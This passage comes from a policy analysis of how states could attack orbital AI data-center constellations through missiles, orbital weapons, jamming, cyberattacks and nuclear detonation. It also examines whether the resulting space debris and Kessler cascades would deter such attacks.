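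An attack on ground stations would take effect immediately, and saboteurs could carry it out without any space weapons. Forethought considers the ground side, including mission control, the weak link in the security of orbital data centers. Having many stations helps, and Turyshev gives a simple way to calculate how much for stations that receive data by laser, which clouds can block. If each station has clear skies 60 percent of the time, and the weather at one has no bearing on the others, the chance that at least one of *N* stations has a clear view is

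1 − 0.4^N.

With eight optical ground stations, the chance that at least one has clear skies is 99.9 percent. If saboteurs destroyed four of them, it would still be 97.4 percent, although the remaining four would have to carry all the traffic. Clouds interfere less with radio stations, but an attacker would also have to disable most of those at once.

Jamming could cut off users without damaging anything. In 2026, Iran jammed Starlink and interfered with satellite navigation so heavily that users lost more than 80 percent of the data sent to them. SpaceX cut the loss to about 10 percent in some areas but never fully restored the service, according to Forethought. A bank could switch to a cable, but a ship or an air-defense battery might not have one, so jamming suits an attacker who wants to hamper forces in one region.

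Over the longest timescale, the value of orbital compute depends on chip plants. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan. If a war stopped production there, computers already in orbit and on the ground would keep running, but nobody could easily replace the ones that failed. An orbital fleet that a country could do without in the first week might therefore be much more valuable a year later.

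## How much of a constellation an attacker could disable, and how fast

An attacker gains by going first only if it can disable much of a constellation before the owner responds. No public test has come close to showing that this is possible. The United States, Russia, China and India have all fired missiles from the Earth's surface at their own satellites, according to National Geographic's *There’s a Space Weapon Circling the Planet. Here's What We Know* (2026). They destroyed these satellites one at a time, and no country is known to have destroyed another's. Estimates of what an arsenal could do to thousands of satellites therefore rest on a few tests, intelligence assessments and arithmetic.

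Much of the public information comes from the American government, which has some interest in stressing what its rivals can do. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) released a new edition of its report *Challenges to Security in Space* in October 2026. In *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*, Deng (2026) quotes a Chinese military commentator, Song Zhongping, who thinks Washington exaggerates these threats to justify its own weapons in orbit. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so it isn't neutral either. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, an American group that studies space security, makes a milder point in *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). She notes that American tracking companies eagerly discuss Russian and Chinese satellites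 but don't talk about American ones. Public accounts of the Chinese and Russian arsenals are therefore fuller than those of the American one, though they may still be accurate.

The weapons differ in how many satellites each attack affects, whether the owner can recover, and whether the owner can tell who did it.

| Attack | Satellites affected | Can the owner undo the harm? | Can the owner trace it? |
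|---|---|---|---|
| Missile from the ground | One per hit | No | Easily, from the heat of the launch |
| Co-orbital weapon | One at a time | Not after a collision | Radar can follow the weapon, but its purpose may be unclear |
| Laser | One at a time | Dazzling wears off, but burned parts stay burned | Often hard, because damage can look like a fault |
| Microwave weapon | One, or several close together | Sometimes, by restarting the electronics | Often hard |
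| Jamming or spoofing | All the links within range | Yes, when the signal stops | Usually, by locating the transmitter |
| Cyberattack | Anything from one to the whole fleet | Usually, if the owner can reload the software | Slowly, and seldom with certainty |
| Nuclear explosion | Hundreds or thousands | No | Sensors would detect the flash at once |

### Missiles

China destroyed an old weather satellite about 865 km up with a missile in 2007. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, China has since turned that missile into an operational weapon against satellites in low orbit. Russia destroyed a dead Soviet satellite about 470 km up with its Nudol missile in 2021. The range between these two altitudes covers most of the 500 to 1,002 km band in which SpaceX may fly Starmind.

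China and Russia may both have more anti-satellite missiles. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers reports that China has a new interceptor, and the Space Force suspects that a large missile seen under a Russian MiG-31 fighter in 2018 is an air-launched anti-satellite weapon. CSIS's 2025 assessment, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), found no known test of an anti-satellite missile by any country since the previous year's edition. But a country can stockpile missiles without testing them, so the lack of tests is weak evidence of how many it has.

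Quantity and time are therefore larger obstacles to a missile attack on orbital data centers than reach, as Burdette found for SpaceX's existing satellites. A smaller obstacle is that, outside the polar regions, satellites in the dawn-dusk orbit pass over a given place only around dawn and dusk, so a country with a few fixed launch sites would have to wait for much of the day to attack them.

### Weapons in orbit

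The Space Force lists probable Russian prototypes of orbital weapons launched in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The last four went into orbits matching those of American national security satellites. In May 2026 Russia used a lot of fuel to move four military satellites close to a commercial radar satellite that supplies images to Ukraine. In October the United States accused Russia of deliberately moving a military satellite close to an American-registered one with links to Ukraine (Livingstone, 2026, *‘The West can’t stop me’*).

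Chinese satellites have made more delicate maneuvers. Kari Bingen, who runs CSIS's work on space security, describes a group of five that flew within a kilometer of one another, two of them only meters apart. In the second half of 2025, two Chinese satellites in geostationary orbit appear to have refueled repeatedly, which no country had done there before. Adams, the DIA's director, notes in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, a statement to Congress, that refueling could extend the range of orbital weapons.

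None of these satellites is known to have damaged another country's satellite. An American general called the Chinese maneuvers "dogfighting," but Samson objects to the word because it implies hostile intent that nobody has established. Clayton Swope of CSIS, who took part in the same discussion, thinks closeness alone is a poor warning sign. He worries more when a satellite enters the orbital plane of another country's satellite, because an ordinary communications or imaging satellite seldom has a reason to be there.

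Planes matter because changing them is expensive. A satellite moving at speed *v* that wants to tilt its orbit by an angle *θ* has to change its velocity by

2 × v × sin(θ/2).

A satellite moving at 7.5 km a second has to change its velocity by about 1.3 km a second to tilt its orbit by ten degrees, which is more than most satellites carry fuel for. Starlink's satellites are spread over many orbital planes, so a single orbital weapon can get close to only a small part of the fleet. Orbital data centers would be easier to approach because they would share the narrow range of planes that stay in sunlight. A weapon already in the right plane could drift from one data center to the next on little fuel.

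An attacker with a dozen reusable weapons, each disabling one satellite a day, would still need 25 days to disable 300, and the operator would notice long before then. If each weapon instead destroyed itself by ramming its target, the attacker could disable only twelve satellites.

On September 14, 2026, the United States became the first country to say publicly that it has weapons in orbit. Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, described them as "on-orbit space control weapons" that could defend American forces. A Space Force spokesperson said "space control" covers both offensive and defensive uses but gave no details. Dinner (2026), in *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*, reports that the service says its aim is deterrence. Lawrence (2026), in *China’s recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat*, reports that China conducted a space test about a month after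 an American disclosure of orbital weapons.

Without knowing how many weapons there are or what they do, nobody outside the American government can judge how many satellites they threaten. The announcement may matter more for how much warning a target would get than for how many satellites are at risk. A missile from the ground gives its target several minutes' notice, but a weapon already nearby may give almost none. Chinese planners now have to assume that some American weapons are in position.

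### Lasers and microwaves

The Space Force says China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors, and thinks stronger ones could damage the satellites' structures by the late 2020s. In 2018, Russia began giving its missile divisions a laser called Peresvet to stop satellites from watching the missiles move. *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites* (Altman, 2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency expects that China could have beam weapons in orbit by the end of the decade.

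Existing lasers threaten spy satellites more than orbital data centers. A spy satellite has to look at the ground, so a laser there can shine straight into its camera. A computing satellite has no such camera, but it does have small sensors that find its orientation from the stars, receivers for its laser links, and very large solar panels and radiators, which a stronger laser might overheat.

Microwave weapons might be better suited to attacking computers because they disrupt electronics directly. Ron Lerch, a Space Force intelligence adviser, told a satellite conference in March 2026 that China was researching powerful ground-based microwave weapons, according to *The US Space Force shares intelligence about threats to space systems*, a summary on a Ukrainian government website. A microwave beam spreads more than a laser beam and might affect several satellites flying close together. No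 country has publicly shown that it can disable a satellite this way, so any estimate of how many satellites an attacker could disable would be a guess.

### Jamming and hacking

The Secure World Foundation looked at 13 countries and found that only non-destructive counterspace weapons are being used in active wars. Lerch ranked jamming of large low-orbit constellations as the fastest-growing threat. Adams notes that Russia announced in July 2025 that it would jam European commercial satellites it thought were helping Ukraine, and that British and German officials accused Russia in November of tracking and jamming their countries' satellites. The United States also has a mobile jammer, called Meadowlands.

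Swope suspects that governments are becoming less reluctant to interfere with satellites. During the Cold War they left satellites alone partly because many served nuclear forces, and interference might have looked like preparation for a nuclear attack. Countries have since found that they suffer few consequences for interfering, so they keep trying a little more.

Jamming acts quickly and affects many users at once, but only in the area around the jammer. In January 2026, Iran took Starlink offline for Iranians by sending its terminals false navigation signals, so that they couldn't determine their positions. Samson says a fix came fairly quickly, although Forethought found that heavy interference in Iran that year left lasting losses. The satellites kept working, and orbital data centers would too under the same attack.

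A cyberattack is the only non-nuclear weapon on the list that could reach a whole constellation, but the record so far is unimpressive. Researchers counted 161 cyber incidents involving space systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine from 2022 to 2025, some of them by volunteers who were still learning. One Russian group called for attacks on ICEYE, a company that supplies Ukraine with radar images, but instead published information about the European Space Agency, which ICEYE isn't part of. But the agency did suffer a series of breaches between 2024 and January 2026, some of them after it said it had fixed the problem.

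The attack on Viasat in February 2022 was far more competent and disabled tens of thousands of terminals within hours. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia for it in May, about ten weeks later. With a similar delay in a crisis, a government whose satellites had just stopped working might have to respond before it knew who was responsible.

An attack that disables Starmind within hours may need years of preparation, which a government would have to do in peacetime. Adams told Congress that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon has been breaking into American infrastructure networks since at least 2019, probably so that it could disrupt them in a crisis or war. Nobody has reported similar access to SpaceX's control systems.

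### A nuclear explosion in orbit

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. It damaged or destroyed a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to National Geographic. Most of them were far from the explosion.

A nuclear bomb in space produces hardly any blast because there is no air to carry it. X-rays and other radiation strike the satellites in view almost instantly. This radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so a satellite twice as far away receives a quarter as much, and the Earth shields satellites beyond the horizon. Most satellites in a constellation that circles the whole planet therefore survive the first second after the detonation.

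The slower damage comes from electrons. Splitting uranium or plutonium leaves radioactive fragments that give off fast electrons as they decay. The Earth's magnetic field traps many of these electrons, which spiral back and forth between north and south while drifting around the planet. Within about a day they form a belt, and even satellites that were on the far side of the Earth during the explosion fly through it many times a day. The electrons reduce the output of solar cells, gradually change the behavior of transistors, and build up charge in insulating materials until it sparks.

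Telstar 1, which relayed the first live television across the Atlantic, failed in this gradual way. Its command circuits began to malfunction in November 1962, engineers got it working again in January, and it went silent for good in February 1963. The failure can't be attributed to Starfish Prime alone, because Telstar's orbit also passed through the natural radiation belts and Soviet nuclear tests that autumn added more electrons. But Telstar was launched on July 10, the day after Starfish Prime, so an operator that rushed replacements into orbit after a nuclear explosion could lose them as well.

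Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Revives Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapons Concerns*, an opinion piece, warns that radiation from a nuclear explosion could disable today's growing constellations, as it did Telstar. A 2001 study for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's specialists in weapons of mass destruction, concluded that one fairly small nuclear explosion could disable all unhardened satellites in low orbit within weeks to months. Pentagon official John Plumb told Congress in 2024 that parts of low orbit might be unusable for up to a year. In its 2026 report, quoted in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026), the DIA expects the "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites."

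Google's tests for Project Suncatcher allow a rough calculation for AI chips. Google's engineers expected a shielded chip in orbit to absorb about 750 rads, a unit of radiation dose, over a five-year mission, or 150 a year. In a proton beam, the chip's memory began to misbehave at about 2,000 rads. If an explosion multiplied the dose rate by *m*, the chip would reach that point after

2,000 / (150 × m) years.

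If the rate rose tenfold, this would take about 16 months. A hundredfold rise would shorten it to seven weeks, and a thousandfold rise to five days. These multiples are only illustrations, and electrons don't do quite the same damage as protons. Solar cells could fail sooner because they sit outside most of the shielding. But some chips might keep running with errors for much longer, since Google's engineers saw no permanent failure from accumulated radiation even at 15,000 rads.

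The DIA and the Space Force both say that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. National Geographic reports that no nuclear weapon is known to be in orbit, although the Russian satellite Kosmos-2553 has tested technology that could help develop one. Livingstone (2026), in *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says*, writes that a war-gaming report found the United States has no tested response to a nuclear explosion in space.

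Any country that used such a weapon would also damage its own satellites, which should discourage China more than Russia. China had 1,506 payloads in orbit by mid-2026 and was aiming for 140 launches that year. Russia launched only 17 times in 2025 and increasingly relies on civilian and commercial satellites, some of them Chinese. A country that expected to lose the competition in space might worry less about spoiling low orbit for everyone.

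### An illustration with 10,000 satellites

Suppose a constellation has 10,000 satellites and the computers on each draw 100 kilowatts, or one gigawatt in total. An attacker that destroyed 300 of them one by one would remove 3 percent of the computing power, or 30 megawatts. If it takes 250 launches to put up a gigawatt, each rocket carries 40 satellites, so eight launches would replace the loss. Forethought's slow case implies about 275 launches per gigawatt. Regulators have cleared 145 Starship launches a year. At that rate, eight launches would take about three weeks, if the satellites were ready and the launch sites were undamaged.

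Starmind's satellites are slightly more powerful, averaging 120 kilowatts each, so destroying 300 would remove 36 megawatts. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, six 100-ton launches would replace them. The age of the constellation makes a bigger difference. If SpaceX had launched only its first 1,000 satellites, losing 300 would remove 30 percent of the constellation.

Forethought's price of $35 billion per gigawatt assumes that launches become cheaper. At that price, replacing the lost 30 megawatts would cost about $1 billion, which is below the cost of 300 missiles by Burdette's estimate.

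The next table keeps the 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts and changes the kind of attack. Every row is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Attack | Satellites lost or stopped | Compute lost | How fast | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 separate hits | 300 | 30 MW | Minutes in one salvo, or a month at ten a day | 8 launches |
| Loss of four whole clusters | 324 | 32 MW | Minutes | 9 launches |
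| Software fault in a 1 percent trial group | 100 | 10 MW | Minutes to hours | Corrected software |
| Software fault in every satellite | 10,000 | 1,000 MW | Minutes to hours | Corrected software, or 250 launches if the satellites can't be revived |
| Nuclear explosion that disables a third | 3,333 | 333 MW | Some at once, many over months | 84 launches, once the radiation has faded |
| Nuclear explosion that disables nine tenths | 9,000 | 900 MW | Some at once, most over weeks to months | 225 launches, once the radiation has faded |

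If each cluster followed Google's illustrative design, with 81 satellites within a kilometer of the center, the constellation would consist of about 123 clusters of 8.1 megawatts each. If fragments of one destroyed satellite disabled the rest of its cluster, four hits would do as much damage as 300 hits on widely separated satellites.

That is the worst case, and the danger to neighboring satellites depends heavily on distance. If a hit scattered 1,500 fragments (about as many as radar could track after the Nudol test) evenly in all directions, a neighbor 150 meters away with 600 square meters of solar panel would be struck about three times on average. The same satellite a kilometer away would have about a 7 percent chance of being struck. Real fragments don't spread evenly, there are many more that radar can't track, and a hole in a solar panel might not disable a satellite. Still, a tight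 cluster would probably lose several satellites to one hit. An operator could reduce the danger by spacing them farther apart, but their laser links would be slower.

An attacker could interrupt training without destroying whole clusters. If losing one satellite stalls its cluster, then hitting one satellite in each of the 123 clusters, just over 1 percent of the total, would stall every training run in the constellation until the operators could restart from saved copies.

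A software fault can disable a constellation without any weapon. In July 2025, a fault in the software that runs Starlink's core network took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Nobody had attacked it, and no satellite was damaged. Starmind would send its traffic through Starlink, so a similar failure could cut off the computing satellites even if their own software was working.

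The operator can limit the damage from faulty software by installing it on a few satellites first. If it notices the problem after updating 1 percent of them, it loses 10 megawatts. This precaution works less well against a hacker, who can keep harmful code inactive until it has reached every satellite. SpaceX could still try Starmind's backup radio, but technicians couldn't visit a satellite that didn't respond.

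The table's figure of one third comes from the Starfish test, but 24 satellites from 1962 are a poor guide to thousands of modern ones. The figure of nine tenths is closer to the 2001 study's conclusion. Replacing nine tenths of the satellites would take about 19 months at 145 launches a year, and it couldn't begin until new satellites could survive the radiation.

### Attacks that are both large and quick

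An attacker that cares about the next few hours will value these results differently from one that cares about the next year. A simple measure of the damage is the power lost multiplied by the time it stays lost. If the owner took 60 days to replace the 300 satellites, it would lose 30 × 60 = 1,800 megawatt-days. A software failure that shut down the whole constellation for two and a half hours would lose it only about 100. The missiles would therefore destroy 17 times as much computing overall, but they would leave the owner with 97 percent of its orbital computing during those two and a half hours, while the software failure would leave it with none.

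A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI research would prefer the larger total loss, and would need to keep destroying satellites for months to make much difference. A government about to launch an invasion or a missile attack might want the short, complete failure. Neither missiles nor orbital weapons could cause that in a constellation of thousands of separate satellites, but they could in a young constellation, a few tight clusters doing one vital job, or the small military networks that missile defense may depend on.

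A nuclear explosion would disable many satellites, but only some would fail at once. The rest would keep working for days or months, long enough for the owner to use them in a war and move other work to the ground. Such an attack therefore suits a government that wants to deny everyone the use of low orbit better than one that wants to blind its enemy briefly.

Only a cyberattack on software shared by the whole fleet could disable much of a constellation quickly without ruining the attacker's own satellites. The attacker can't fully rehearse such an attack without revealing it, so it can't be sure that the attack will work or how soon the owner will recover. That uncertainty should make a cautious government reluctant to base a war plan on the attack. But the next software update may close the attacker's way in, so a government that has spent years getting into a rival's control system may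 feel pressure to use its access early in a crisis.

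## Whether debris would restrain an attacker

A missile that destroys a satellite leaves a cloud of fragments that may hit anyone's satellites, including the attacker's, so some people expect debris to deter attacks. *Mutually Assured Destruction in Low Earth Orbit* warns that an exchange of missiles could start a "mutually assured Kessler catastrophe," a chain of collisions that ruins low orbit for both sides. Others fear that debris would make an attack worse, because a few hits could spoil an orbit that the whole world uses. Both can be right, because debris would hurt a country with thousands of satellites but do little harm to one with none.

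### What past tests left in orbit

These are the main tests in which countries destroyed their own satellites with missiles.

| Test | Altitude | Tracked fragments | Still in orbit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985 | about 525 km | about 285 | None |
| China, 2007 | 865 km | 3,536 | About 2,100 |
| United States, 2008 | about 250 km | about 175 | None |
| India, 2019 | about 300 km | about 400 | Few or none |
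| Russia, 2021 | 470–480 km | More than 1,500 | 4 |

Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) gives the Chinese total, and Gopalan and Honnappa's *Averting 'Gravity'* (2026) gives the number remaining. Most of the other figures come from Orbital Radar, a satellite-tracking website.

After the Russian test, US Space Command expected the debris to stay in orbit for years and potentially decades, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*. Nearly all of it came down within five years, partly because solar activity peaked around 2024. An active Sun heats the upper atmosphere and makes it swell, which increases the drag on anything in low orbit. If the same test had taken place just before a period of low solar activity, the fragments would have stayed up longer.

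China's test was much worse. Nearly 60 percent of its tracked fragments are still in orbit after 19 years. The Secure World Foundation counts 2,773 surviving pieces from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian counterspace tests, and this test produced about three quarters of them.

The impact that breaks up a satellite throws some fragments higher and some lower. The 2009 collision between a Russian satellite and an Iridium one at about 790 km spread debris between 200 and 1,700 km, according to *Space Sustainability* (2026). In November 2024 the International Space Station, which flies at about 400 km, had to dodge a piece of the weather satellite that China had destroyed 17 years earlier at more than twice that height.

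### Altitude and the Starmind shells

Fragments come down because they run into thin air, lose speed and sink into thicker air. At these altitudes, the air gets roughly three to five times thinner with every 100 km. Debris usually falls within several years from 500 km but may last for decades at 700 km. A dead satellite can stay up for centuries at 800 km and for a thousand years or more at 1,000 km. Light, flat fragments fall sooner than compact ones because the air pushes on a larger area for each kilogram, which is partly why two fifths of the Chinese debris has already come down.

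Starmind's shells run from 500 to 1,002 km. If an attacker destroyed satellites in the lowest shell, most of the debris would be gone within several years and SpaceX could rebuild there. Debris from the highest shell would outlast any war and pass through all the lower shells as it sank. An attacker would therefore aim low to protect its own satellites, or high if it wanted to ruin the orbit. SpaceX plans to put nearly all the satellites above 600 km, so an attacker trying to avoid long-lasting debris could target only a small share of them.

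A small fragment can do great damage because it typically meets a satellite at about 10 km a second. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* calculates that a one-kilogram piece at that speed carries 50 million joules, about the energy of 12 kg of TNT. Under a rule NASA uses, a satellite shatters if the impact delivers more than 40 joules for each gram of its mass. A two-ton satellite would therefore shatter if hit by a fragment of about 1.6 kg. Smaller pieces would be more likely to puncture a panel or radiator, or wreck one piece of equipment.

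### How a debris cascade builds

In *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites* (1978), the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned that collisions would create fragments, which would cause more collisions and eventually surround the Earth with a belt of debris. This process is called a debris cascade, or Kessler syndrome.

The number of collisions grows faster than the number of objects because every object can hit every other. Among *n* objects there are

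n × (n − 1) / 2

possible pairs. A thousand objects make 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 make 1,999,000. Doubling the population therefore doubles the risk to each object and roughly quadruples the total number of collisions, if nobody dodges.

Estimates for 1976 and 2026 fit this rule fairly well. *Collision frequency among non maneuverable objects* (García-Pelayo, Fernández de la Cigoña and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kessler's figures for 1976 implied one collision about every 77 years among 3,866 objects. For May 2026, it gives a rate of one about every four years among the 16,054 objects that can't maneuver. The number of objects has roughly quadrupled, so the square rule predicts about 17 times as many collisions, compared with about 20 times as many in the paper.

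They estimate a 72 percent chance of a collision among these objects in the next five years, but a collision need not be a disaster. They list eight confirmed collisions since 1991, and only the one in 2009 produced more than 37 fragments. The calculated rate barely changed between 2021 and 2026, so they consider their results inconclusive on whether a cascade has begun.

Frequent collisions become a cascade only if the fragments of one shattered satellite shatter, on average, more than one other before they fall. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026), Lewis assumes that a break-up leaves 112 fragments heavy enough to do this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of destroying another satellite. If the fragments stay up for five years, they will destroy about 0.6 satellites on average, and the process will die out. If they stay up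 for 50 years, they will destroy between five and six, and it will grow. Even then, the first of these break-ups would take about nine years on average, so a cascade can be both unstoppable and slow.

Published models mostly describe slow processes too. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) notes that a cascade can take decades to centuries to develop. *On the Increased Risk of Kessler Syndrome by Anti-Satellite Tests* (Liang, Fanto and Signoracci, 2023) finds that using or testing anti-satellite missiles can dramatically raise the probability of runaway debris growth. Universe Today describes research in which a cascade destroys every satellite within forty years of an anti-satellite test. Nearly twenty years after China's test, there are far more working satellites than before it, so that scenario would require either a much larger attack or a sharp change in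 the trend.

Gopalan and Honnappa examine how the change might be sharp. Most debris models assume that satellites always dodge equally well, but tracking networks and onboard computers can handle only so many close approaches at once. In their model, the chance that a satellite fails to avoid a threatening fragment is

α + (1 − α) × q / (q + Q)

where *q* is the number of fragments, *Q* measures the capacity to avoid them, and *α* is the failure rate when there are hardly any. If *α* is 5 percent, failures rise to 52.5 percent when *q* equals *Q*.

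In Gopalan and Honnappa's model, some settings allow the same launch rate to sustain two stable conditions, one with few fragments and one with many. Once an orbital shell tips into the worse condition, returning to the launch rate at which it tipped isn't enough to recover. In one example, operators have to cut launches to 26 percent below that rate. More reliable maneuvers raise the tipping point but also increase the cut needed to recover. The model covers launches, not attacks, and gives no dates. But an attack would add fragments all at once, and a large one could presumably push a crowded shell into the worse condition at a launch rate that was previously safe.

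### The CRASH Clock

Because a cascade is slow, Thiele and colleagues proposed a measure of more immediate danger. Their CRASH Clock estimates the average time until a potentially catastrophic collision in low orbit if every satellite stopped maneuvering. The table's dates and times come from the paper and the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page. The last column is calculated from those times, assuming collisions happen at random.

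| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a potential collision within a day |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| January 2026 | 3.8 days | 23% |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

To calculate the clock, the researchers divide low orbit into layers one kilometer thick, count the tracked objects in each, and treat them like molecules of a gas that collide at random. They cautiously count two satellites passing within 10 meters as a potential collision, since satellites with long solar panels might touch at that distance. When they cut the distance to 4.8 meters, the figure for June 2025 rose from 5.5 days to 23. Even at the shorter distance, the figure had fallen steeply since 2018. The clock doesn't measure how close a cascade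 is. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which did lasting damage without closing the ocean.

Safety in orbit depends heavily on constant dodging. Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance maneuvers in a year (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). That is about 970 a day, up from about 275 in early 2024, though part of the increase comes from SpaceX's decision to dodge smaller risks. One maneuver can also force others. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) describes how one piece of debris from the Russian test set off 27 further maneuvers within Starlink.

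A cyberattack creates no debris directly, but it could cause collisions if it stopped a large fleet from dodging. At the May 2026 value, an outage of two and a half hours across low orbit would carry about a 4 percent chance of a potential collision, and a two-day outage about 55 percent. Most of this danger comes from SpaceX's Starlink satellites. In June 2025 the clock for collisions involving Starlink alone was about six days, barely longer than the overall clock. A hacker who disabled SpaceX's maneuvers would therefore put everyone's satellites at risk, but would probably not cause a collision if they restored control within hours.

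### What an attack would add to a million satellites

Lewis calculated how many satellites each of 16 planned or existing constellations could maintain without increasing the amount of debris. Above the lower of his two thresholds, the number of fragments rises and then levels off, while above the higher one it keeps rising without limit. Starmind exceeds the higher threshold even in an orbit that contains nothing else.

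His assumptions mostly favor the operators, including that avoidance removes 99 percent of the collision risk and that only 1 percent of satellites fail. Using the larger satellites that SpaceX has described to the FCC doesn't change the result. But the model sets no time limit on debris growth, so it doesn't show whether Starmind would become unusable in ten years or a thousand.

Whether the smaller projects would exceed Lewis's higher threshold depends on the altitude and size of their satellites. Cowboy Space Corporation wants to put up to 20,000 data center satellites in dawn-dusk orbits between 700 and 1,000 km. At 700 km, Lewis puts the threshold at about 40,000 satellites the size of Amazon's internet satellites, or about 17,000 the size of Starlink's. At 1,800 km, the top of Blue Origin's proposed range, the threshold is less than one satellite.

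These results could weaken deterrence. If a constellation would eventually fill its orbit with debris anyway, an attacker can justify a strike as merely hastening that outcome.

A rough calculation shows how quickly an attack might matter. If *F* fragments and *S* satellites share a volume *V*, each satellite presents an area *A*, and they meet at speed *v*, the expected number of impacts per second is

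F × S × A × v / V.

This estimate assumes that 10,000 large satellites orbit at altitudes between 700 and 1,000 km, a volume of about 200 billion cubic kilometers, and that each presents 400 square meters to debris. That is half the area SpaceX gives for a Starmind satellite, because fragments will often meet the panels at an angle. If an attacker destroys one satellite and leaves 3,500 tracked fragments spread evenly through the volume, the fragments will hit other satellites about 22 times a year without avoidance maneuvers. If avoidance prevents 99 percent of these impacts, one will occur about every four and a half years.

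If the attacker destroyed 300 satellites, the debris would include about a million trackable fragments, more than thirty times the number of objects in today's catalog. Without avoidance, these fragments would hit satellites about 18 times a day, so within three weeks they would have caused more impacts than the missiles did. If satellites avoided 99 percent of these collisions, about 66 a year would still occur. The owner's losses would therefore depend mainly on whether it could find and track a million new objects. Trackers already take time to catalog the fragments of a single break-up.

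Real fragments would at first follow the orbit of the satellite they came from rather than spread evenly, so in a dawn-dusk constellation they would travel alongside many of that satellite's neighbors. The danger rises when fragments and satellites meet head-on. After the Russian test, some satellites in sun-synchronous orbits had what trackers called "conjunction squalls," because the fragments' orbits periodically lined up with theirs in the opposite direction. eoPortal reports tens of thousands of close approaches in some weeks.

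Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) raises the possibility that debris could become thick enough to block launches. That would take much more than 300 hits. A rocket with a cross-section of 500 square meters that took ten minutes to cross the same volume would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of hitting one of the million tracked fragments. If smaller dangerous pieces were thirty times as common, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000. Companies could still launch rockets through the debris, but keeping satellites there would be expensive.

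### Debris as a deterrent

As a deterrent, debris has one advantage over a threat of retaliation, since it can hit the attacker's satellites even if the government that was attacked decides not to respond. *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, describes the effects of such debris as permanent and indiscriminate, and points out that they could disrupt satellites the attacker's own forces need.

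How much debris restrains an attacker depends on what the attacker owns in orbit. In the earlier example, two states that both relied on satellites had a threshold of 30/200, or 15 percent. Suppose debris from a missile attack in orbit by either side would add 40 to each state's losses. A state then loses 70 if it strikes first and 240 if it is struck, so the threshold rises to 29 percent. Debris would hardly restrain a state that has almost nothing in orbit and faces a rival that depends on satellites. Its threshold was 30 percent, and if debris added only 2 to its losses, the threshold would rise to 31 percent.

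Debris also deters only attacks that create it. A state worried about its satellites may prefer to bomb its rival's anti-satellite missiles on the ground, which puts no fragments in orbit. Its loss from striking first stays at 30, but its loss from waiting and being struck is still 240, so its threshold falls to 12.5 percent. Debris can therefore discourage the rival from firing at satellites while giving their owner a stronger reason to attack the rival's missile bases early.

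The delay before debris destroys other satellites further weakens the deterrent, since a government that thinks it is about to lose a war may not care much about satellites it will lose five years later. Debris also kills hardly anyone and builds up gradually, so it inspires little of the fear that restrained the nuclear powers. The first few hits would add little to the debris already in orbit, so the prospect of debris discourages an attack on hundreds of satellites more than an attack on three.

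Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test is evidence that even a fairly direct risk from debris may not restrain an attacker. Orbital Radar notes that the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their return vehicles. Two of them were Russian, so Moscow accepted a danger to its own cosmonauts for the sake of a peacetime test, though it may have misjudged where the fragments would go.

China has more to lose from debris than Russia does. The U.S. Space Force reports that debris has already damaged the window of a Shenzhou spacecraft, and that China had to launch an uncrewed replacement in an emergency. China will have stronger reasons to avoid a war that creates debris as it launches more satellites.

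No country has yet destroyed another's satellite. Debris may have deterred governments, but they may also have feared retaliation or found jamming cheaper, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much debris contributed. An attacker who worries about debris can use jammers or lasers instead.

### States with few satellites

A state with almost nothing in orbit might even welcome a cascade. *Risks to the Strategic Domain of Space From An Ablation Cascade*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, suggests that adversaries without space programs might find a cascade useful for denying low orbit to the United States. North Korea, for example, has large missiles and owns very few satellites, although it has never shown that it can hit a satellite.

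A small arsenal could do more damage through debris than through direct hits. In the rough calculation above, 50 hits would destroy 0.5 percent of the 10,000 satellites. The fragments would cause about 1,100 further impacts a year if the surviving satellites couldn't dodge, or about 11 if they avoided 99 percent of those impacts. The threat therefore becomes serious only if the debris overwhelms the owner's tracking, and a small state couldn't know beforehand whether 50 missiles would be enough to do that.

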